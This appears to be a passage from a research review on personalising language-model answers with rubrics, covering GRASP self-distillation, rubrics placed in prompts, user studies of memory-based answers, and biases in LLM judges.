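A checklist can also over-personalise. One user who liked factual answers to social questions asked whether animals go to heaven or hell, and chose a sympathetic reply about "a happy place" over a noncommittal one. P-Check had turned the user's general preference for facts into two essential criteria, scientific consensus and empirical evidence, even though science can't answer this question. With P-Check's weights, the sympathetic reply scores 8.5 and the noncommittal one 20.1.

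### How GRASP trains a model with rubrics it won't have later

GRASP, from September 2026, uses the rubric in training instead of in the prompt. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization*, test it on LaMP-QA, a benchmark of questions that people posted online with a longer explanation of what they wanted. The model sees the question and the person's earlier posts, but not the explanation, which supplies the rubric, a list of about five aspects a good answer should cover.

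One person wants to know whether Jewish law forbids eating bone marrow, but their question doesn't mention Judaism. In the hidden explanation, they ask whether marrow counts as blood and request references to the Tanakh, the Hebrew Bible. The rubric's three aspects are the comparison with blood, religious rulings and references to the Tanakh.

GRASP trains with two copies of the same model. The student reads the question and ten retrieved posts. The teacher reads those too, along with the rubric and the hidden explanation. Training then works as follows:

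1. The teacher answers each training question with the rubric in its prompt. A judge scores how well it covers each aspect, and only questions with full marks on every aspect stay in the training set.
2. The student writes an answer to one of these questions without the rubric.
3. At each point in the student's answer, both copies read the words so far and give a probability to every possible next token. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own here.
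4. The training loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.
5. The student's parameters change to reduce the loss, while the teacher's stay fixed.

The loss at one position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

loss = sum over tokens *v* of *p*ᵀ(*v*) × log(*p*ᵀ(*v*) ÷ *p*ˢ(*v*)),

where *p*ᵀ and *p*ˢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. GRASP averages it over the whole answer.

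Suppose the student has written "You could order the", and the only possible next words are "chicken" and "salmon". The teacher, which was given the information that the user dislikes fish, assigns 80% to "chicken" and 20% to "salmon". The student assigns 30% and 70%. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.53. If training moves the student to 70% and 30%, the loss falls to about 0.03. A single low score for the whole answer wouldn't show that this word was the problem.

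The student can't memorise the rubrics of future users, so it has to learn to infer what people tend to want from their current and past requests. Similarly, PrefEval fine-tuned a model on answers written with a reminder, and the model learned to follow preferences without one.

In a check on 90 new answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the average divergence from the teacher fell from 1.10 to 0.44 after training. In one answer, training raised the probability of "cat" after the words "Given your" from almost zero to 87%, close to the teacher's 99%. The student had learned to mention the user's cat without being given a rubric.

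### GRASP's results and the shuffled rubrics

The table gives the average coverage of the rubric's aspects, in per cent, across LaMP-QA's three subject areas. PlanPers is an earlier method that predicts the aspects and puts them in the prompt.

| Model | Question only | Retrieval | PlanPers | GRASP, shuffled rubrics | GRASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 52.6 |
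| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.2 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 42.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 42.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.1 | 51.8 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 61.8 |

GRASP beats retrieval by 10 to 12 points. Both use the same question and the same ten posts when answering, but only GRASP has trained on questions with rubrics, between 9,000 and 20,000 of them. Two other methods that train on the rubrics do less well. One fine-tunes on the best of five answers and gains at most 2 points over retrieval. The other uses coverage as a reward in reinforcement learning and ranges from 6 points above retrieval to 2 below.

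In the shuffled test, Qiu and colleagues gave the teacher rubrics that belonged to other questions. The student's scores fell to the level of retrieval or slightly below. The gain therefore depends on the rubric fitting the question. Extra text in the teacher's prompt can't explain it, nor can practice at writing answers that cover a list of points.

However, the rubric may only have to fit the question, not the person. Shuffling can give a question about bone marrow the rubric of someone asking about, say, guitar strings, so the rubric matches neither the topic nor the person. A student could gain a lot just by learning what people who ask about religious food laws usually want to know. Retrieving the person's earlier posts adds only 1 to 2 points for the three Qwen models, which is consistent with this explanation. A stricter test would swap rubrics between people who asked nearly the same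 question, or train GRASP without the earlier posts.

The teacher's prompt also includes the hidden explanation, which contains everything the rubric was drawn from. When the teacher got only one randomly chosen aspect of the rubric, the student still made 64% to 75% of the full gain over retrieval. One aspect may be enough to produce most of the gain, or the explanation may have supplied the others. Testing a teacher with the explanation but no rubric would show how much the rubric contributes.

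In LaMP-QA, the rubric at least comes from the user's own words. An assistant that had to guess the rubrics for its training data might get some wrong, and *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a student model that copies a teacher with a wrong rubric learns the wrong probabilities.

A larger model was no substitute for the rubrics. When Qiu and colleagues used retrieval with a larger model from the same family, such as Gemma 2 27B instead of 9B, the gains were inconsistent, and in some cases the larger model did worse. With retrieval, Qwen2.5-14B scored only 2 points more than Qwen2.5-7B, while GRASP added 11 points to the 7B model. A larger model may write better, but it has no more evidence about what the person left out of the question. Using the larger model as GRASP's teacher brought no clear advantage either.

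### Rubrics in the prompt

PlanPers tests putting a rubric in the prompt. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B uses the question and earlier posts to predict which aspects the person cares about. An unmodified model then writes the answer with those aspects in its prompt.

The retrieval prompt already contains a reminder, because it asks for a personalised answer that takes the earlier posts into account. With the same posts available, adding the predicted aspects raises coverage by 4 to 10 points. This is closer than anything in PREF to a direct comparison between a rubric and a reminder for writing answers. But the planner was trained on thousands of rubrics, and the test grades answers on the same kind of aspects. A planner would also have less to infer from a stated preference such as "I dislike fish".

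For Qwen3-4B, PlanPers almost matches GRASP, at 61.4% against 61.8%, and scores higher on questions about society and culture. Putting a predicted rubric in the prompt therefore works about as well for this model as training the writer. Model size matters more here than for retrieval. The same planner adds 4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for Qwen2.5-14B, so the larger model seems to make better use of the rubric.

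*Group Preference Alignment* (Mondal, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) also puts learned rubrics in the prompt, but for groups of users instead of individuals. The researchers collected conversations from Microsoft Copilot and WildChat, a public set of chatbot logs, and had GPT-4o find the points where users seemed pleased or annoyed. GPT-4o then compared two groups, such as novice and expert programmers, and listed the preferences on which the groups differed most.

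These become rules in the prompt. When a novice asks how to use a settings file with Docker, a tool for packaging software, the rules require basic explanations and step-by-step guidance. The model then explains in simple terms where to save the file and how to list the settings in it.

The researchers compare this method with three others. One gives the model no information about the group. Another tells it to tailor the answer to, for example, a novice programmer. In the third, the writing model first describes what such a user would expect and then follows its own description. None is a plain reminder, because none asks the model to respect something the user said earlier. The second comes closest, but it names a group instead of a preference.

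GPT-4o judged the answers while playing a member of the group. The table shows the learned rubric's win and loss percentages, with ties left out.

| Group | Writing model | Against no group information | Against naming the group | Against the model's own criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice programmers | Llama 3 8B | 65.8 to 25.0 | 60.4 to 32.0 | 56.4 to 37.4 |
| Novice programmers | Gemma 2 9B | 69.3 to 30.4 | 57.0 to 43.0 | 57.5 to 41.9 |
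| Expert programmers | Llama 3 8B | 57.1 to 42.0 | 61.1 to 38.3 | 57.4 to 41.5 |
| Expert programmers | Gemma 2 9B | 44.9 to 54.3 | 58.2 to 40.6 | 56.3 to 42.9 |
| Creative writing, US users | Llama 3 8B | 45.5 to 53.5 | 55.5 to 42.5 | 67.0 to 31.0 |
| Creative writing, users in China | Llama 3 8B | 58.5 to 23.9 | 53.6 to 28.7 | 52.1 to 32.3 |

The learned rubric beats the other two kinds of group instruction in every comparison, but it loses to no instruction for US users and for experts using Gemma. In those two cases, the ordinary answer was apparently already close to what the judge preferred. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the base models lean towards these groups by default. An instruction to personalise can then make a good answer worse.

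The methods use different information. The learned rubric draws on thousands of conversations, naming the group adds only a label, and the model's own criteria come from its existing associations with novices or experts. GPT-4o also wrote the learned rubrics, while the much smaller Llama or Gemma model wrote its own criteria. The learned rubric's advantage could come from the conversations or from being written by a stronger model.

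Swapping rubrics between countries gives some evidence that their content matters. In a test with 50 prompts per group, answers written for US users with the US rubric beat the unmodified model's answers in 64.1% of comparisons. The rate fell to 42.3% with the Indian rubric and 39.5% with the Chinese one. But in the larger comparison above, the US rubric's win rate against the same kind of baseline was only 45.5%. The size of the benefit for US users is therefore very uncertain, even if the wrong rubric does harm.

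The layout of a rubric may matter too. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) extract principles from 20 pairs of better and worse answers and put them in a model's prompt, either as a numbered list or as a prose description of how the assistant should behave. Against a DPO-trained version of the model, the prose version won 70% of comparisons and the list won 47%. The gap was smaller with other ways of choosing the 20 pairs, and in one of the five the list did better. So P-Check's lead over a persona probably comes from criteria that address the question at hand rather than from the checklist format.

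Their other results are consistent with this. A judge preferred answers written with the principles to those written without them 78% of the time on maths problems, but 55% of the time, close to chance, on a mixture of everyday requests. One fixed set of principles helps little when the next question could be about anything. These principles describe a whole dataset, so the experiment supports putting rubrics in the prompt in general, but not personal rubrics specifically.

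### Grading by the criteria used to write

Suppose a model reads "I dislike fish" and writes a rubric that rules out all seafood. A writer using that rubric avoids prawns, and a grader using the same rubric gives the answer full marks. A zero-shot answer that suggests prawn tempura fails, although this user loves prawns. The rubric appears to have improved personalisation, but the experiment has measured only whether the writer followed the rubric.

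In the first step of GRASP's training, the judge checks the teacher's answer against the same aspects the teacher has just read. Gemma 2 9B fully covered every aspect for 37% of questions, and Qwen3-4B did so for 81%. These figures measure how well a model follows a list, but they do show that having the right criteria in the prompt doesn't guarantee an answer that meets them.

GRASP's main test is less circular because the student is never given the test rubric. But the judge that scores the test, Qwen2.5-32B, also selected the training questions. If it gives credit for a passing mention of an aspect, training will favour teachers that mention aspects in passing. The two other methods that train on the rubrics rely on scores for the same aspects, so this bias can't easily explain GRASP's lead over them. It could inflate the lead over retrieval, which involves no training.

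Under its instructions, the judge also checks only whether an answer covers an aspect. GRASP's answer about bone marrow got full marks on all three aspects, while the retrieval answer scored 33%. GRASP's answer quotes a verse from Leviticus, as the person had hoped. But it also describes marrow as generally permissible and then includes it in the prohibition on blood, so someone who wanted to know whether they could eat it would still be unsure.

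In *Group Preference Alignment*, GPT-4o both writes the rubric and judges the answers, although the rubric isn't included when it judges. Any fixed bias about what novices like could therefore affect both the rules and the verdicts. Mondal and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts against those of only six programmers and four readers of creative writing. GPT-4o agreed with novice programmers 81% of the time, with experts 74%, and with US readers 69%. Agreement was lowest for the US readers, for whom the rubric's benefit was also least certain.

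A test on LaMP-QA could avoid the problem by giving the writer two of a person's five aspects and having the judge score only the other three. A higher score than with a reminder would mean that the criteria had helped the model infer what the person wanted beyond the two aspects it was given.

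## Real users' choices: what a written rubric misses

In most of the experiments so far, a language model decided whether an answer suited the user. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) asked the users themselves, recruiting 87 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to list facts about them and their recent questions, then added events from the past month.

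For each question, a search picked nine of these memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered twice, once with the memories and once without. Participants compared the two answers, without knowing which was which, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They made 1,047 judgements, and 821 remained after the researchers removed 75 repeats and the unreliable responses.

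Participants saw only pairs in which the memories had changed the answer substantially, so the results don't show how often memory helps in ordinary use. The memories were also mostly habits and events, such as relaxing by watching TV, and few were constraints like an allergy, which a user would nearly always want an assistant to respect.

### Whether people liked the personalised answers

The researchers tried three instructions for using the memories. The table shows what participants preferred, in per cent.

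| Instruction to the model | With memories | Without memories | About the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memories where they are relevant | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Always look for ways to use memories, and mention them | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

The harder the instruction pushed the model to personalise, the less often people preferred the result. If the 821 judgements were split evenly between the instructions, the drop from 43.3% to 34.6% is about two standard errors, so it is probably real.

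The writing model mattered more. With the middle instruction, people preferred the memory answer more often than the plain one for GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%). For Gemini, they preferred the plain answer more often (59.5% to 30.7%).

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found something similar with facts drawn from real chat logs. They gave five models only the facts that most of their three human raters had considered relevant to the request. The raters still judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be equal to or worse than generic ones. But the raters were judging answers meant for other people, so they may have missed some that the actual user would have liked.

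### Predicting the choices

To test automatic judges, the October researchers kept the 291 pairs in which a participant had called one answer "much better". These choices were more stable than the "slightly better" ones. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they picked the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first said "much better" and 58.6% if they had said "slightly better".

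A language model wrote the rubric. In each of five rounds, it read ten comparisons along with the participants' choices and proposed ten criteria to explain those choices. It then merged the duplicates. One run produced twelve criteria, three of them about the use of memory. The researchers always tested a rubric on people whose choices hadn't been used to write it. The rubric is therefore shared, not personalised like PREF's, although the judge also read the user's memories.

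| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Always pick the answer without memories | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 judging directly | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 judging with the rubric | 59.6% |
| Model trained on other participants' choices | 72.8% |

The gap between direct and rubric judging is four or five pairs out of 291, which is well within sampling error, since the standard error of each score is about 2.9 points. Both methods judged the same pairs, so the significance of the gap depends on how often they disagreed. The rubric judge got about 13 more of Gemini's pairs right and about 9 fewer of the other two models' pairs, so the methods disagreed on at least 22 pairs. With that many disagreements, a net difference of four or five could easily be chance.

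Neither judge clearly beats always picking the answer without memories. The separate results for each writing model imply that people usually chose the answer with memories for GPT-5.2 and Opus 5, and the one without for Gemini. Following that pattern, knowing only which model wrote the pair, would have been right 64% of the time, more often than either judge.

The trained model uses the same kind of criteria as the rubric judge. For each criterion, it takes the difference between the two answers, or a property of the pair as a whole, as a number *x*. It learns a weight *w* for each criterion and a constant *b*:

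P(user prefers the memory answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₂*x*₁₂)))

Its 13-point lead over the rubric judge is about 38 pairs, too many to put down to chance. Both work from similar written criteria, so the rubric judge's main problem was probably how it combined them.

Having more headings and being longer had the two largest weights, followed by how relevant the memories were to the question and whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user. The three memory criteria alone predicted 62.5% of choices, and the other nine predicted 67.0%. The researchers had told the rubric judge not to prefer an answer just because it was longer or more personal. That instruction is sensible for judging quality, but it may have made the judge worse at predicting what people would pick.

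Training also corrects a general bias toward the memory answer. In a version of the test that combined both orders of the answers, the direct judge picked that answer 67.2% of the time, compared with 45.0% for participants. The constant *b* alone can remove much of that excess. The study doesn't show how much of the gain comes from this correction and how much from the weights.

The researchers note that 72.8% approaches the 73.9% agreement in the repeated comparisons, but a predictor could score higher than that. Suppose each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability *p*, independently of the other choice. Two choices then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 73.9% when *p* is about 85%. A perfect predictor of settled preferences would therefore match a single choice about 85% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on 46 repeats, but it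 suggests that the trained model still misses a good deal.

### Why rubrics do better on PrefEval

PREF picked the right answer 92% to 98% of the time on PrefEval's constructed items, where only one option fits a stated preference. A single criterion, such as "contains no fish", is enough to answer each question. The benchmark defines the option that fits the preference as correct, even if the user would have liked another one better.

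In one pair from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a user with a presentation due the next afternoon asked when to work on it. Their stored memories said they were most productive around noon, so the answer that used these memories scheduled the main session from 12:00 to 2:00. The plain answer suggested late morning or early afternoon, and added an evening rehearsal and a final check the next morning. The user rated the plain answer "much better" and gave no reason. They may have wanted the fuller plan, or noon may already have passed. A rubric built from the stored fact about noon would probably have picked the other answer.

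Even a complete list of criteria may not determine which answer wins. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers to "How can I get to campus?" One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and is very short. On a rubric with those four criteria, each answer meets two. If the first two criteria are weighted 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and swapping the weights reverses the result.

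When a rubric gives no weights, a judge that names a winner must decide the trade-off itself. Pan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 conflicts of this kind, each in both orders, without saying how to resolve them. It picked a winner 44% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases it didn't state the assumption behind its choice. When they told it to withhold a verdict on conflicts, it always did.

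The scores on each criterion also depend on who gives them. Pan and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people rate the same pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, then give an overall preference. They declared an answer the winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three people's ratings.

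The 0.6% may be too low, because people may adjust their ratings to fit a verdict they have already reached. But the comparison shows that a model can write the right criteria for a user and still score an answer differently from how the user would, which is a problem for personalised rubrics.

Learning a person's weights from their choices helps with some conflicts. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 raters to narrow down the weights that rater might be using. This settled 110 comparisons that the strict rule had left open, and correctly predicted 90 of the 106 in which the rater had a clear preference. The result is promising, but it relied on the raters' own scores for each criterion, which an assistant wouldn't normally have.

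### How much of a preference criteria can capture

Some of what people value may be hard to put into criteria. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a preference articulable if written criteria can capture it, and tacit if people share it but struggle to state it. Their October study uses 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted and which stories readers voted for. The judgements cover 42 prediction tasks in coding, maths, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour.

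For each task, the researchers compared three predictors:

- one that uses only computer programs, such as a check that a code change passes its tests
- one that adds written criteria, which a language model scores, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles
- a full model trained on the texts and the judgements themselves

They measured each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

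(AUC with criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For votes on Reddit stories, the criteria reach 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the share is 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or 57%.

Criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, maths, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. They captured more of experts' choices than of crowd votes. When the full model and the criteria-based predictor picked different Reddit stories as the best response to a prompt, readers' favourite was the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based predictor's.

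The researchers used four methods to find criteria, estimated how much any undiscovered criteria could add, and tried better prompts and stronger judges. None of this closed the gap. But no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a good fiction editor might have done better.

The full model can also gain from signals unrelated to quality, such as a story's posting time. Correcting for more of these signals lowered its score on the Reddit task from 0.79 towards 0.73. By the formula above, a score of 0.73 would raise the criteria's share to about 72%, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

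These estimates describe preferences that groups share, so they don't mean a rubric can capture 61% to 85% of one user's choices. Spangher and colleagues count individual taste as noise. A dislike of fish is easy to put into words but would hardly show up in the votes of thousands of people. One person's unstated taste in prose might be harder to capture than the group's.

The gap could also matter for methods that use a rubric to pick the best of several drafts. In another test, both predictors ranked the same pools of stories and answers, most of them written by models. The full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top-ranked text was only at about the 60th percentile by the full model. Selecting by written criteria may therefore lose some of what people like without anyone noticing, although people did not judge these texts.

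### Answers that only sound personal

A judge can also mistake a familiar tone for personalisation. In *APM* (May 2026), Spohn, Girrbach and Akata had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 questions twice, first with no special instructions and then with a prompt to write as if it knew the user well. The prompt contained no information about any user. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then rated the answers from 1 to 10.

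| What the judge rated | Ordinary answers | "As if it knew the user" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalisation, with no user profile | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| Personalisation, with a list of the user's traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| Personalisation, with a description of a person | 0.81 | 1.78 |
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 |

The average of 0.81 is below the bottom of the scale, so the judge can't have followed its instructions. Still, the judge clearly rewarded the tone when it had no profile to check against. A profile removed most but not all of this effect, even though the judge rated the answers worse overall.

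Spohn and colleagues have a judge rate ten narrow properties of an answer one at a time, such as how persuasive or casual it is, instead of asking how personal it is. They invent users and randomly decide whether each one wants more or less of a property. Suppose the judge gives every answer 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness. That counts as 8 for users who want persuasive answers and as 11 − 8 = 3 for those who don't. The average is 5.5, the middle of the scale, whatever the judge's bias.

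A judge answering narrow questions could still overrate persuasive answers, but the random preferences cancel that bias. In a check, ordinary answers averaged 5.52 and those with the fake familiarity averaged 5.42. However, because the users' tastes are arbitrary, a good score shows that a method can find and follow a preference, not that real people would like the result.

Stating a preference still helps on this stricter test. With an instruction stating the user's strongest style preference, Qwen3.5-27B's answers beat its ordinary ones 2.88 times for every loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from another family, the ratio was 1.64. When a classifier had to infer the preference from two earlier messages, the ratios fell to 1.79 for Qwen and 1.40 for Llama.

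Judges can also reward an answer for mentioning the user. Zhang and colleagues found that several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Human raters showed almost no preference, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such answers down. Models that wrote these phrases more often also tended to reward them more, which adds to the problem of a writer and grader sharing the same criteria. The best judge's ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.37, but the human raters' correlation with one another was about 0.33, so part of the disagreement arises because the task is subjective.

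How much this matters for an earlier result depends on what its judge had to decide. PrefEval's judge is given the preference and checks whether the answer violates it, so a friendly opening can't make a violating answer pass. The reminder's large gains there are therefore probably real. RealPref's awareness scale is more likely to be affected because it rewards mentioning the preference.

Researchers could measure how much an answer's style affects its score by adding a condition in which the model only pretends to know the user. They could also have the judge score each answer against a different user's preferences. If a reminder or rubric raised that score nearly as much as it raised the score against the right user's preferences, most of the apparent gain would come from style.
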